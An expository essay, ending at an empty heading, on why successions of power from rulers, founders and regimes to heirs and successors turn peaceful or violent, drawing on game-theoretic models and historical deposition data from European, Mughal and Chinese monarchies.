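# What historical successions of power show about transfers from creators to their successors

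## Creators, successors and how their conflicts are studied

Succession is the passing of power from one holder to the next. Often the old holder created the new one or put it in its position, as when a king fathers the heir who replaces him or a founder builds the company whose directors later dismiss her. According to an essay on OUPblog, the empires of Alexander the Great, Genghis Khan and Charlemagne all fell apart in succession conflicts, Alexander's among his generals and the other two among grandsons. Historians, political scientists and economists have studied why some transfers are peaceful and others violent. Their findings also interest people who ask what would happen if AI systems took over important decisions from the humans who built them.

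On 25 October 1555 the Holy Roman Emperor Charles V told the notables of the Low Countries, assembled in Brussels, that he was giving up the territory to his son Philip. He gave Philip Spain in January 1556. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Abdication of Emperor Charles V (1555/56)*, Charles had gout, his religious policy in the Empire had failed, and his family was pressing him for a settlement. The Imperial title was harder to hand on because electors chose the emperor, so Charles sent commissioners to negotiate with them and with his brother Ferdinand, his intended successor. He then retired to a monastery at Yuste in Spain and died there a free man in 1558.

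A century later the Mughal emperor Shah Jahan, who ruled much of India, fared worse. He had given each of his four sons provinces to govern, and he favoured the eldest, Dara Shikoh. When he fell seriously ill in September 1657, the sons went to war. In May 1658 Aurangzeb and his younger brother Murad Bakhsh defeated Dara at Samugarh, near Agra, in a battle with some 50,000 men on each side. Aurangzeb took the throne, executed Dara and Murad within a few years, and confined his father to the fort at Agra, where Shah Jahan died in 1666.

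No law made Dara the heir. *Prologue*, the opening chapter of the historian Faruqui's study of the Mughal princes, describes an "open-ended system of succession" that lasted 181 years. In a lecture summarised by the Mittal South Asia Institute (2014), Faruqui said that emperors who tried to reduce their sons' powers provoked rebellions. He also said that the winners of succession wars normally spared the defeated princes' followers and took them into the new order. In his view, each war left the nobility more diverse and more meritocratic.

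The law of inheritance is only one possible explanation for the contrast between the two emperors. Philip was the undisputed heir, while Dara was only the favourite. But Charles also wanted to give up power, which Shah Jahan did not, and Charles had one legitimate son while Shah Jahan had four. Either of these differences might explain as much as the law does.

### Five pairs of creator and successor

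A successor is a person, group or organisation that takes power from its creator, the person or group that made, trained, appointed or built it. Five kinds of creator-successor pair have enough cases and scholarship to compare.

The most familiar case is a ruler and his heir. Creation here means birth and upbringing, so the word fits exactly when the heir is the ruler's own child. It fits less well under agnatic seniority, under which a ruler's next eldest brother inherits before any of the ruler's sons, because a ruler does not create his brother. Ferdinand succeeded his brother Charles V in the Holy Roman Empire but was not his creation in any strong sense. Naming an heir can itself cause conflict between the two, because the heir then has both a motive and the means to remove the ruler early. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem.

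Rulers also create soldiers, by recruiting, training and paying them. The term "creator" fits well when the ruler picked men who had no other patron, and less well when a commander took over an army that an earlier ruler had raised. A leader creates a protégé by appointing him. The appointment makes the protégé's career, but he may well bring allies and ambitions he already had.

The word "creator" applies even more loosely when a regime gives way to a new political order. The outgoing government creates its successor only in the sense that it writes, or helps to write, the constitution and election law under which others will govern. The people who win under those laws may be old opponents whom the regime spent years trying to suppress. Finally, a founder does build a firm, but the founder's successor is a manager chosen by investors and directors, quite possibly someone the founder never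 hired.

These differences limit how widely a finding applies. A ruler who trained a soldier from boyhood had years to shape the boy's loyalties, while a junta that drafted an election law had no comparable hold over the party that won the election. Evidence about one case supports few conclusions about the other until someone shows that the same mechanism is at work in both.

In all of these pairs, the danger comes from inside. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) cites Svolik's (2012) count of how authoritarian leaders left office between 1946 and 2008. Most of the exits were unconstitutional. Members of the ruling elite organised more than two-thirds of those, and the leaders had promoted many of the people who removed them.

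### Peaceful, forced and violent transfers

A transfer is peaceful when the creator dies naturally in office, retires, or leaves when a settled rule ends his term. It is forced but bloodless when others remove him against his will before any of these happens, and nobody dies. Examples are a coup that ends in exile and a board's vote to dismiss a founder who wanted to stay. A transfer is violent when killing forms part of it, whoever the victims are. Shah Jahan's overthrow therefore counts as violent even though he was imprisoned rather than killed, because two of his sons and a great many soldiers were killed.

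Scholars make these distinctions differently, which changes the figures. Kokkonen and Sundell studied 961 European monarchs who ruled between 1000 and 1800. They count a monarch as deposed if domestic rivals murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war, so their category mixes forced exits with violent ones. John Morby's older dynastic tables leave murders and nearly all deaths in civil war out of the count of depositions. Among elective monarchs, whom a small elite chose, usually from a single royal family, 49% were deposed by Kokkonen and Sundell's definition and 21% by Morby's.

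*Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a dataset on the leaders of 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. An exit is classed as regular if it followed the country's rules and conventions, as with retirement, a term limit or a lost election. It is irregular if domestic opponents broke those rules, usually by using or threatening force. The dataset separately records the worst thing that happened to the leader within a year of leaving office.

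| Manner of exit | Leaders | No punishment | Exile | Prison | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Irregular | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |

An "irregular" removal is not necessarily violent. Most of the 567 leaders who lost office this way survived, many of them abroad, but about one in five died as a result, compared with roughly one in six hundred of those who left by the rules.

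Medieval and early modern kings ran a similar risk, but they could lose their lives, whereas a founder dismissed by the board loses a job and may keep a fortune in shares. *Killing Kings* (Eisner, 2011) traced 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800 and found that about 15% were murdered, or roughly 1,000 murders per 100,000 years of rule. A University of Cambridge summary of the study notes that this rate is above the threshold for "major combat" among soldiers in a present-day war.

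For this reason, rates should not be pooled across the five pairs. If 15 kings in 100 die by murder and 40 founders in 100 lose their posts, the average of 27.5% measures neither risk. The stakes also affect how leaders behave. Goemans and colleagues argue that a leader who expects prison or death after losing office may find it rational to escalate a war he is unlikely to win, while a leader who expects a comfortable retirement would not. An arrangement that persuades a founder to leave might therefore fail to persuade a dictator. Researchers can still compare direction and relative size across pairs, by testing whether some feature of a succession lowers the risk among kings and whether a similar feature lowers the different risk among founders.

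### Measuring risk over time

Relative risk can mislead because reigns and careers differ in length. In an invented example, 100 kings under one succession rule (a law or settled custom that determines who takes power next and when) reign for a total of 2,000 years, and rivals depose 20 of them. Another 100 kings under a different rule reign for a total of 1,000 years, and rivals depose 30. The share of kings deposed is 20% in the first group and 30% in the second, a modest gap. But the first group reigned for twice as long, so it had one deposition per 100 years of rule, compared with three in the second group.

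The hazard ratio is the risk of an event per unit of time in one group divided by the risk in another. Here it is 1 divided by 3, or about 0.33, so in any year a king in the first group faced a risk two-thirds lower than a king in the second. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means double the risk.

Natural deaths complicate the calculation, because a king who dies naturally after twelve years might have faced a revolt in the thirteenth. Statisticians count his twelve years as survival and leave him out after that, a practice called censoring. Kokkonen and Sundell do this with a Cox model, which compares monarchs still on the throne at the same point in their reigns and adjusts for other measured differences, such as whether the country had a parliament. The model works whether danger rises or falls over a reign, but its basic form requires the ratio of danger between groups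 to stay constant.

### Did the institution cause the peace?

A low hazard ratio shows that a rule and safety went together, but not whether the rule caused the safety or creators who were already secure adopted the rule. This question applies to almost every finding about succession, and a few more invented numbers show how badly a naive comparison can go wrong.

A succession rule can appear to protect kings when it has no effect, because strong kings are more likely to adopt it. Suppose there are 50 strong kings and 50 weak ones, and rivals depose 10% of the strong and 50% of the weak, whatever the succession rule. If 40 of the strong kings adopt a new rule because they can impose it on their nobles, but only 10 of the weak ones can do the same, rivals will depose 18% of the kings who adopted the rule and 42% of those who didn't.

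| | Strong kings | Weak kings | Depositions | Share deposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | 40 (4 deposed) | 10 (5 deposed) | 9 of 50 | 18% |
| Old rule | 10 (1 deposed) | 40 (20 deposed) | 21 of 50 | 42% |

The new rule appears to cut the risk by more than half even though it has no effect. This is a selection effect, a misleading correlation that arises because the cases with a feature already differed from the rest. Comparing strong kings only with other strong kings should correct for it, but no chronicle contains a measure of a king's strength.

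The same doubt applies to the figures on leaders' fates. Irregular removal may expose leaders to prison and death, or leaders who have done things that would bring them prison or death may refuse to leave by the rules, so that only force can remove them. Both are probably true to some degree, and the table cannot show how much each contributes.

Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge that their result could arise because only states with sufficiently consolidated royal power adopted primogeniture, inheritance by the eldest son. They therefore compare each state only with itself, before and after a change in its succession rule, which removes any advantage that a country had throughout the period. Twelve states in their data changed their rule, and in the comparison within states primogeniture was still associated with fewer depositions. This method improves the study, but it cannot deal with a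 dynasty that grew strong in one generation and changed the law in the next, because the strength and the law would then have appeared at about the same time.

Selection also enters the same data in a second, less visible way. Kokkonen and Sundell count a succession law only if at least one succession then followed it and the new monarch survived his first year without being deposed. This is a reasonable way to check that the law was applied in practice, but it means that a rule that collapsed at its first trial is never recorded, and its collapse is attributed to the old system. Since European monarchies were moving towards primogeniture over these centuries, the bias would tend to make primogeniture look better than it was. Kokkonen and Sundell also tried a measure based on long periods of actual practice and found essentially the same results, but a long period of practice is itself a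 sign that things were going well.

A stronger design uses an instrumental variable, an outside shock that changes the supposed cause without otherwise affecting the outcome. Economists who study family firms have used the sex of the owner's first child. Suppose 1,000 owners retire, and the first child was a son for half of them and a daughter for the other half. In the first group, 60% hand the firm to a child; in the second, because of old prejudices, only 40% do. Some years later, the firms in the first group earn an average of 8% on their assets and those in the second earn 9%. Because the sex of a first child is effectively random, the owners' talents should be similar in the two groups. The extra 20 percentage points of family succession therefore lowered average returns by 1 point, and dividing −1 by 0.20 gives an estimated effect of −5 points. Strictly, the estimate applies only to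 firms whose choice of successor depended on the child's sex.

Studies that use the first child's sex to estimate the effect of family succession must assume that it affects a firm's performance only through the choice of successor. *Planning for Family Succession* (Domnisoru and Miller, 2025) presents evidence against this assumption from Finnish population registers. Self-employed parents whose first child was a daughter went on to have 2.55% more children than those whose first child was a son; among people who had always been employees, the difference was 1.25%. Daughters were also less likely than sons to study their father's field or to work in his firm. The child's sex therefore affects how many candidates there are and how well the family has trained them, as well as who gets the job. The effect on family size is small, but the gap in training is a bigger problem. A firm may do badly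 because its heir was unprepared, and the estimate would then mix the effect of choosing a family successor with the effect of failing to train daughters.

*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) uses inbreeding in Europe's dynasties as an instrument to estimate how monarchs' ability affected their states. Kings inherited their thrones whatever their abilities, and centuries of marriage between relatives made some of them less able than others in a nearly random way. Ottinger and Voigtländer conclude that able rulers substantially improved their states' performance and influenced their borders. Where a parliament checked the monarch, the ruler's ability no longer affected the state's performance. These findings help show how much depends on a succession, but they cannot settle whether primogeniture kept kings safe, because inbreeding changed the quality of the king and not the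 rule that put him on the throne.

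## Why a ruler and a named heir come into conflict

A ruler who expects to die in office can name an heir or leave the question open, and either choice puts him in danger.

If a ruler leaves the succession open, the danger comes from the people around him. Generals, ministers and nobles support him because he shares income and offices with them, and most of them, as Kokkonen and Sundell explain, would rather keep what they have than risk trying to seize the throne. But they know he will die, and to preserve the regime and their positions they need to agree on a successor in advance. Without a named heir, they have no obvious person to agree on, so each of them prepares for a struggle. Political scientists call this the coordination problem. A ruler can lose his throne to it while he is still healthy, because the others will rally around a successful plotter, which gives an ambitious general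 a reason to move early. Montesquieu thought that contenders who expected prison or death if they failed had a far stronger reason to seize power than princes in a country with a clear line of succession.

Naming an heir gives the elite someone to agree on, but it also gives the ruler a potential rival. The political scientist John Herz named this the crown-prince problem in a 1952 article on dictatorships. The danger grows with time, because followers gather around an heir they expect to rule one day. In *Autocracy* (1987), the economist Gordon Tullock wrote that an anointed heir has strong motives for assassinating the dictator and "reasonable security that he will get away with it" (quoted in Li, Yu and Zhang, *Successor's Dilemma*, 2015).

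Tullock also thought that a large age gap between ruler and heir would reduce the danger. Suppose a ruler of 60 can expect to live another ten years. His son of 30 can wait, take the throne at 40 and perhaps reign thirty years, so a coup would gain him ten extra years at the risk of his life. The ruler's brother of 57 would be 67 by then and might reign only a few years, if he outlived the ruler. Tullock therefore advised that "the son is wise to simply wait for his father to die". Kokkonen and Sundell, who built their study of European monarchs around this argument, add that a young heir reassures the elite, who can expect decades of rewards from him.

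Most modern autocrats decline to groom a successor, which *The perennial problem of succession* (OUPblog, 2022) attributes to fear of the crown-prince problem. *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession* (Lee, 2026), an undergraduate thesis that draws partly on newly collected data, found that autocracies had formal successors only about 21% of the time between 1966 and 2023. That figure excludes informal heirs, such as the son whom Kim Jong-il of North Korea prepared for power but whose name he kept from the public until the year before his own death. Fear may not be the only motive. *The problem of succession* (Taylor, 2001), a preliminary draft, models a self-interested ruler who leaves the succession open because he gains power by playing the candidates off against one another.

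### A model of the ruler and the heir

Herz and Tullock located the danger in the heir's ambition. Zhou (2021), in *Last step to the throne*, argues that an heir who would rather wait may still rebel because he fears the ruler will remove him. Zhou models this as a game between a ruler ("she") and a candidate for the succession ("he"). The candidate's power relative to the ruler's, S, starts between 0 and 1. The game runs over many periods, each with four stages.

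1. Designation. If there is no heir, the ruler decides whether to name the candidate. Chance then determines whether she dies in this period, with a probability that rises as she ages. If she dies without an heir, the regime falls into chaos. If she has named one, he takes the throne with probability S + w (or 1, if the sum is larger). Here w stands for institutional protection, such as a law of succession that other people respect.
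2. Power acquisition. If the ruler survives, the heir decides how hard to build up his power. High effort brings a large gain with some probability and a small gain otherwise. Low effort always brings the small gain, because members of the elite drift towards a named heir even when he does nothing to attract them.
3. Challenge. Both players now see how strong the heir is, and he decides whether to rebel. A rebellion succeeds with probability S and ends the game whichever way it goes.
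4. The ruler's decision. If the heir has stayed loyal, the ruler either keeps him, in which case the next period begins, or strips him of his title, which ends the game.

The payoffs depend on how the game ends.

| Ending | Heir receives | Ruler receives, besides income while she reigns |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler dies naturally, heir takes the throne | R | ηR |
| Ruler dies naturally, heir fails to take the throne | −b | 0 |
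| Heir rebels and wins | R | −b |
| Heir rebels and loses | −b | 0 |
| Ruler strips the heir | −b | 0 |

R is the value of the throne and b is the penalty for losing, which Zhou sets equal for both players. The ruler collects an income r in every period she reigns, and if she defeats her heir or strips the heir of that status, she collects it until she dies. The fraction η measures how much she cares about the regime after her death.

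Zhou assumes that the heir receives nothing for his years as crown prince, because the heir could not keep any wealth from those years unless he took the throne. By Zhou's count, Chinese rulers have stripped 27 crown princes of the title since 221 BC, and the same ruler or the next one executed 21 of them (78%). Zhou does not separate heirs who had plotted from heirs whom the ruler merely suspected, so nobody can tell from the count whether innocent princes died as often as guilty ones. But the count does justify a large b, because a crown prince who lost his title could expect to lose his life as well.

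### When striking first makes sense

To illustrate how fear works, suppose the throne is worth R = 10, the loss from a failed rebellion is b = 5 and the heir's power is S = 0.4. If he rebels now, he gains 10 with probability 0.4 and loses 5 with probability 0.6, so his expected gain is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1, which is the same as 0.4 × 15 − 5.

Now suppose the heir waits, and the ruler is certain to die in the next period. Institutional protection of w = 0.3 raises the heir's chance of taking the throne to 0.7. With a discount factor of 0.9 (10 next period is worth 9 today), waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.7 × 15 − 5) = 4.95, so an heir who feels safe should wait.

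But the ruler may strip him of his position first, a loss of 5. If q is the probability that she does, waiting is worth 4.95 × (1 − q) − 5q, or 4.95 − 9.95q. When q exceeds 3.95 ÷ 9.95, or about 40%, this falls below 1, the value of rebelling at once, so the heir does better to rebel even though he will probably lose. The throne is worth no more to him than before, and he rebels only because he fears losing his position.

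The same calculation for other levels of power shows that a stronger heir needs less provocation.

| Heir's power | Value of rebelling now | Value of waiting if safe | Rebelling is better if the risk of being stripped exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2 | 2.25 | 59% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 4.95 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 7.65 | 29% |

Protection makes the heir more patient. If w were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the heir with power of 0.4 would be certain to inherit as long as he kept his title, and he would rebel only if the risk of losing it were above 57%. With no protection, waiting would be worth 0.9, and he would rebel even if he trusted the ruler completely.

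This arithmetic simplifies Zhou's model. It treats q as given, whereas Zhou's ruler chooses by comparing her own payoffs, and the heir anticipates her choice. It also gives the ruler only one more period to live, and in the full model a ruler that close to death would keep her heir. The heir has to fear a healthy ruler, and because he would inherit from her later, waiting is worth less than 4.95.

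The ruler makes a similar calculation. Suppose the rest of her reign is worth 8 to her if she is healthy, and she expects the heir to rebel soon with a 40% chance of success. Keeping him is worth roughly 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 5 = 2.8, while stripping him secures the full 8, so she strips him even though she would probably have defeated him. If she is dying, the rest of her reign might be worth only 1. If she values the regime's future at half of R, keeping the heir adds 0.9 × 0.7 × 5 = 3.15, and removing him would protect little.

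A ruler and her named heir would both be better off if she kept him as heir and he waited to succeed her. She could promise not to remove him as heir, and he could promise not to rebel, but no court can enforce either promise when the ruler is absolute, and either of them may have good reason to break theirs once the balance of power shifts. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise fails to prevent conflict because the person who makes it will later be free to break it.

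### Honeymoon, suspicion and transition

In Zhou's model, the danger of conflict rises and then falls over the course of the relationship. In the first phase, a honeymoon, the heir is weak, the ruler can safely ignore him, and he builds up his power as fast as he can. There is no conflict in this phase because a healthy ruler who can choose when to name an heir will not name someone strong enough to threaten her at once.

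The ruler and the heir grow suspicious of each other as the heir gains power. The ruler tolerates his power up to a limit, which rises over time but more and more slowly. The heir's best response is to keep a low profile. This delays the conflict, but members of the elite keep moving to his side, so his power grows anyway. If the ruler stays healthy for long enough, the heir will eventually reach her limit. When he sees that coming, he stops hiding and gathers strength for a fight.

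In the last phase, the power transition, the ruler is close to death. Stripping the heir of his position would protect her only briefly and would leave the regime without a successor, so she lets him keep it. He may still be tempted to take the throne early, but she is likely to die before he tries.

If an heir stays weak to avoid the ruler's suspicion, other contenders will push him aside when the ruler dies. In a 1978 article on Chinese politics, which Li and colleagues quote, the political scientist Lowell Dittmer wrote that a favourite needs his own power base or he will perish with his patron, but that the patron tends to regard building one as a betrayal.

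A reign can skip the dangerous middle phase if the ruler's health fails quickly, so that the honeymoon runs straight into the transition. Spain came close to this pattern. Francisco Franco was already an old man when he named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969. According to Li and colleagues, the prince promised to preserve the regime and made no attempt to take power early. After Franco died in 1975, power passed peacefully to Juan Carlos, who quickly replaced the regime with a democracy.

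Zhou finds some support for the model in imperial China, where an empress's son took precedence over the sons of other consorts and so had some institutional protection. Emperors took an average of 1.56 years to appoint a crown prince whose mother was the empress and 3.56 years to appoint any other. Heirs who were empresses' sons came into conflict with the ruler in 4 of 46 cases (8.7%), compared with 20.1% for other heirs. The rate also rose with the number of brothers, from 13.1% for heirs with five or fewer to 30% for heirs with more than ten. Zhou's explanation is that rulers tolerate less from an heir when they have others who could replace him.

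These percentages are unadjusted, and the lowest is based on four conflicts. An empress's son may also have had powerful relatives on his mother's side who could protect him whatever the custom was. The figures on brothers may partly reflect the length of the reign, since an emperor with more than ten sons had probably reigned for a long time, leaving more years in which a quarrel could break out.

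Li and colleagues studied patience using a sample of 169 modern dictators who had held power for more than ten years. Between 60 and 67 of them named an heir (the working paper gives both figures), and around three in five of those heirs took power. Heirs who had grabbed for power aggressively were less likely to inherit. The heir's age at appointment, used as a sign of how long he could wait, made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence against Tullock, because the sample is small and rulers may choose heirs who already seem patient. The finding on aggression is also suspect, because a ruler who has destroyed his heir has a strong incentive to describe him as a plotter.

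### Mao Zedong's two heirs

Mao Zedong brought down two successive heirs, Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao. Li and colleagues write that both "allegedly" sought an early takeover, but they present no evidence that Liu did. By their account, Mao chose Liu in the 1950s because he was concerned for his own ideology after Nikita Khrushchev attacked Stalin's record in the Soviet Union. In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a mass campaign that restored his dominance over the party, and Lin, the defence minister, replaced Liu as heir.

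Lin Biao had helped to build the cult of Mao, and the party formally recognised him as Mao's heir in 1969. According to The China Project's *Lin Biao flew too close to the sun*, he and Mao had openly fallen out by the autumn of 1970, and by the summer of 1971 Mao was publicly accusing him of political errors. Lin died on 13 September 1971 when his plane crashed in Mongolia. The official verdict is that he had been plotting a coup, code-named 571, since early that year, and that when he learned Mao intended to purge him, he ordered his son Lin Liguo, an air force officer, to assassinate Mao.

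Several historians reject the part of this story that concerns Lin himself. In *The Tragedy of Lin Biao*, Teiwes and Sun describe a reluctant heir with little interest in politics, who followed Mao's wishes as far as he could discover them and advised a friend to be "passive, passive and again passive". They conclude that he most likely knew of no plot. They also doubt the evidence. A party military historian told them that the published 571 plan drew on the confessions of the son's collaborators, and a general who gave some of the most important testimony later claimed to have invented parts of it. The China Project sees little reason to question the plan's authenticity, but reports that the historians Qiu Jin and Yang Jisheng also believe the son made the plans on his own, probably without his father's knowledge.

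If these historians are right, Lin is a poor example of an heir too greedy to wait. He kept a low profile, as an heir under suspicion should in Zhou's model, and Mao turned on him anyway. Any plotting in his household seems to date from the last months of his decline, when his family had good reason to fear Mao. The timing also fits, since the break came about four years after Lin's appointment, while Mao still had six years to live. But Teiwes and Sun offer a simpler explanation, that Mao promoted Lin and then discarded him for reasons that had little to do with any ambition of Lin's. The surviving evidence does not settle whether Mao acted out of fear or caprice, since either would have led to much the same events.

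### The heir as a shield

Zhou deliberately leaves out any help that an heir might give the ruler while she is alive. Konrad and Mui (2015), in *The Prince*, focus on that help. They accept that naming a prince creates a dangerous rival (the "elevated threat effect"), but argue that he can also protect the ruler against everyone else (the "barrier effect"). Lee describes their game as having three players: a ruler, a prince and a duke, who represents the rest of the elite. The prince has a better chance than the duke of overthrowing the ruler, but he sides with the ruler when the duke attacks, so the duke has to defeat them both.

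Whether the ruler gains depends on how dangerous the duke is. In another invented example, the duke is certain to attack and would defeat a lone ruler 40% of the time, but a ruler and prince together only 10% of the time. A prince who rebelled would win 50% of the time. The ruler is safer with a prince if the chance of the prince rebelling is below 75%. If the duke attacks only one time in four, that limit falls to about 16%. A ruler with many enemies can therefore accept a less reliable heir than a ruler with few.

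Lee objects that the barrier effect depends on a prince who is committed to defending the ruler and can never join the duke. In Lee's own model, the heir may turn his new power against the ruler, and naming an heir makes the ruler safer only in a narrow range of cases. Lee adds that the people the ruler passes over may attack early, before the heir has consolidated his position. Shah Jahan's younger sons had a similar motive in 1657, when their father fell ill and Dara Shikoh seemed likely to inherit the Mughal empire. Only about a fifth of autocracies have a named heir, which also suggests that heirs do not usually protect rulers, although rulers could be mistaken about their own interests.

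Konrad and Mui's account should hold where the ruler faces serious rivals outside the succession and the heir owes his position entirely to the ruler, so that the rivals would have no use for him after a coup. Zhou's should hold where the elite is quiet, the heir has followers of his own and the ruler is healthy enough to have many years of rule to lose. A single reign can move from one situation to the other. An heir with no followers protects the ruler well at first, but he looks more like a threat as the elite gathers around him over the years.

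### How a fixed order of succession can raise the risk

A law that fixes the order of succession should calm both sides by giving the heir less reason to fear for his inheritance, but Zhou points out that it also takes away the ruler's control over timing. A ruler who is free to choose will name a weak candidate early and a strong one late, when she has less to lose. Under a fixed order, she has an heir as soon as she takes the throne, however powerful he already is. If he is strong and she is healthy, the model predicts immediate conflict. Even without a fixed order, better protection for the heir can increase the risk of conflict, because it may encourage the ruler to name him sooner and so give him more time to build up his power.

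Zhou's example is Saudi Arabia, where the throne has passed among the sons of the founder, Ibn Saud, and where kings began to name a deputy crown prince as well as a crown prince. So when Salman became king in 2015, his heir was Muqrin, whom the previous king had chosen. Salman soon removed him, and within about two years he also removed the next crown prince, Mohammed bin Nayef, and gave the position to his own son Mohammed bin Salman, then 31. Zhou reads this as the conflict that a fixed order of succession produces when heirs are already powerful. But Salman may simply have wanted his son to succeed him, in which case he would have removed even a harmless heir.

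The model implies that the effect of a fixed order depends on whom it puts next in line. Under agnatic seniority, the heir is a brother close to the ruler in age who has had decades to build alliances. Under primogeniture, the heir is often a child when his father takes the throne, so the honeymoon can last for years. Zhou and Tullock both favour the eldest son, Tullock because the son can wait and Zhou because the son starts out weak. They would disagree about a grown son with his own army and a healthy father. Tullock would expect the son to wait, while Zhou would expect father and son to grow afraid of each other.

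## Fixed rules of inheritance in monarchies

In the year 1000, only a few states in Iberia reserved the crown for the king's eldest son, but by 1801 every surviving European monarchy did. Between those dates, European kings ruled under three succession rules, and several countries changed from one to another. The fates of kings under each rule can be used to test Tullock's argument that a ruler is safest with an heir young enough to wait.

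### What each rule offered

In an elective monarchy, the royal family in effect inherited the throne, and the nobles chose which member would rule. The historian Fritz Kern, whom Kokkonen and Sundell cite, thought the purpose of the election was to find a strong man to lead the country in war. An elected king also had no crown prince to fear. But nobody knew who would win the next election, so the coordination problem remained.

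In some elective monarchies, it gradually became the custom for the king to appoint his successor. This was of limited help, because kings delayed the choice or changed their minds after making it. Doubt about whom Edward the Confessor had chosen led to the Norman invasion of England in 1066.

Agnatic seniority, in which the throne passed from brother to brother, was common in Slavic countries, including Poland under its first dynasty and the principality of Kiev. When the last brother died, the throne went to the eldest brother's eldest living son. Everyone knew who came next, and he was nearly always a grown man who could command an army. But he was about the same age as the king and had younger brothers waiting behind him, so Tullock and Zhou would both expect trouble from him.

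Primogeniture produces a single heir, a generation younger than the king, without anyone having to choose him. It is weak in war because the throne can pass to a child. When King John of England died in 1216, his heir, Henry III, was nine. According to OUPblog, the elderly knight William Marshal led the regency and had to fight a civil war in which a French prince tried to take the throne, and the regency gained support by repeatedly reconfirming Magna Carta.

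### Depositions between 1000 and 1800

Kokkonen and Sundell classified 961 monarchs of 42 states by the succession rule in force. They used the state's succession law if it had one, and established custom otherwise.

| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Deposed, by Morby's narrower count | 8% | 21% | 43% |
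| Average reign (years) | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Depositions per 100 years of rule | 0.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Average age on taking the throne | 26.0 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Average age gap to successor (years) | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |
| Succeeded by a son | 56% | 25% | 22% |
| Succeeded by a brother | 10% | 10% | 24% |

The rate of depositions per 100 years, calculated from the share of kings deposed and the average length of reign, was less than a fifth as high under primogeniture as under election. The difference in length of reign is harder to interpret, because a deposition cuts a reign short and kings who start young tend to reign longer under any succession rule.

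The last two rows show that practice followed the rules only loosely. Under seniority, fewer than a quarter of kings passed the throne to a brother, and more than half had a successor who was neither brother nor son. Some kings had no living brother, and in other cases a rival presumably pushed the rightful heir aside.

When Kokkonen and Sundell adjusted only for the general trend over time, the hazard of deposition was 75% lower under primogeniture than under election, and about twice as high under seniority as under election. After they added controls for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, the hazard was still 63% lower under primogeniture, but the difference between seniority and election was no longer statistically significant.

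When the comparison within states also accounted for whether rivals had overthrown the previous king, the hazard was 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. The published test statistic implies a 95% margin of error from roughly 37% to 82% lower, so the benefit is clear, though its size is uncertain. Morby's count of depositions gives a reduction of 79%.

Kokkonen and Sundell conclude from the same models that a king was better off with no clear heir than with one of his own age. This is a stronger claim with less evidence behind it. Only 124 monarchs ruled under seniority, and estimates of their risk of being deposed range from 1.3 to almost 12 times that of elected kings, depending on the model and the definition of a deposition. All the estimates put the risk higher under seniority, but none is a good guide to how much higher.

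### Sons, brothers and young kings

If Tullock was right, primogeniture should protect kings because sons, unlike brothers, wait to inherit. A full test would require every heir's name and birth date, which many states' records lack, so Kokkonen and Sundell looked at who took the throne next. Kings followed by a brother were four to six times as likely to have lost the throne to domestic rivals as kings followed by a son. Once the model included the successor's relationship to the king, the estimated reduction in hazard from primogeniture shrank from 58% to 48%, as expected if part of the benefit came from sons' patience.

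The fourfold gap is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the way a king loses his throne affects who gets it. Conspirators who overthrow a king seldom crown his son, and a brother who seizes the throne counts as the king's successor in the data because he rebelled. Sons would therefore rarely succeed deposed kings even if sons and brothers were equally patient while they waited. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge that they measured the successor after the outcome, and they defend the test only as the best one available.

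Kokkonen and Sundell also found that each extra year of age on taking the throne raised the hazard by about 2%, so a man who became king at 50 faced some 80% more danger than one who did so at 20. They attribute this to a young king's ability to promise the elite decades of rewards. The effect was too small to distinguish from chance when they used Morby's count. The University of Cambridge summary of Eisner's research reports nearly the opposite, that young monarchs were especially likely to be murdered, and gives the presumed killing of Edward V of England as an example. Both findings could be right, because Kokkonen and Sundell's model assumes that danger changes steadily with age and would miss a pattern in which children were in great danger and men in their twenties were safest.

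### Parliaments

Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney (2013) offer a different explanation for the growing safety of European kings. As Broadstreet's *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit* summarises their study, reigns in Western Europe and the Islamic world were similar in length in the eighth century, after which European reigns grew longer. European kings depended on feudal lords for troops, and the lords could demand limits on royal power in return. Lords with privileges to protect had less reason to rebel. Sultans who bought slave soldiers did not need to make such bargains. The timing supports this account in one respect, since European reigns began to lengthen hundreds of years before primogeniture became widespread in the twelfth century.

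Kokkonen and Sundell included parliaments and succession rules in the same models. In comparisons across states, the hazard of deposition was about half as high where a parliament met at least once in the century. This benefit disappeared in comparisons within states, where the hazard ratio was 1.13. The margin of error ran from about 0.6 to 2, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a halving.

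So countries with parliaments had safer kings, but kings did not become noticeably safer when their country acquired a parliament. Perhaps some lasting feature of those countries, such as a wealthy and well-organised nobility, produced both the parliaments and the safety. The measure is also crude, because a parliament that met once in a hundred years counts the same as one that met every year.

Kings may also have called parliaments when they were in trouble. *The Politics of Succession* (2022), which Kokkonen and Sundell wrote with the political scientist Jørgen Møller, finds that parliaments met more often around successions and that this tendency weakened as primogeniture spread. If it was mainly insecure kings who sought consent, parliaments could have helped them and still show no benefit in the figures, much as people who take medicine are on average sicker than people who do not.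 In his review *Kokkonen et al., The Politics of Succession*, the medieval historian Jonathan Lyon (2023) has doubts about the data because they show significantly more parliamentary meetings in the eleventh century than in any later one, which makes him wonder what the researchers counted as a parliament.

### Civil wars and royal relatives

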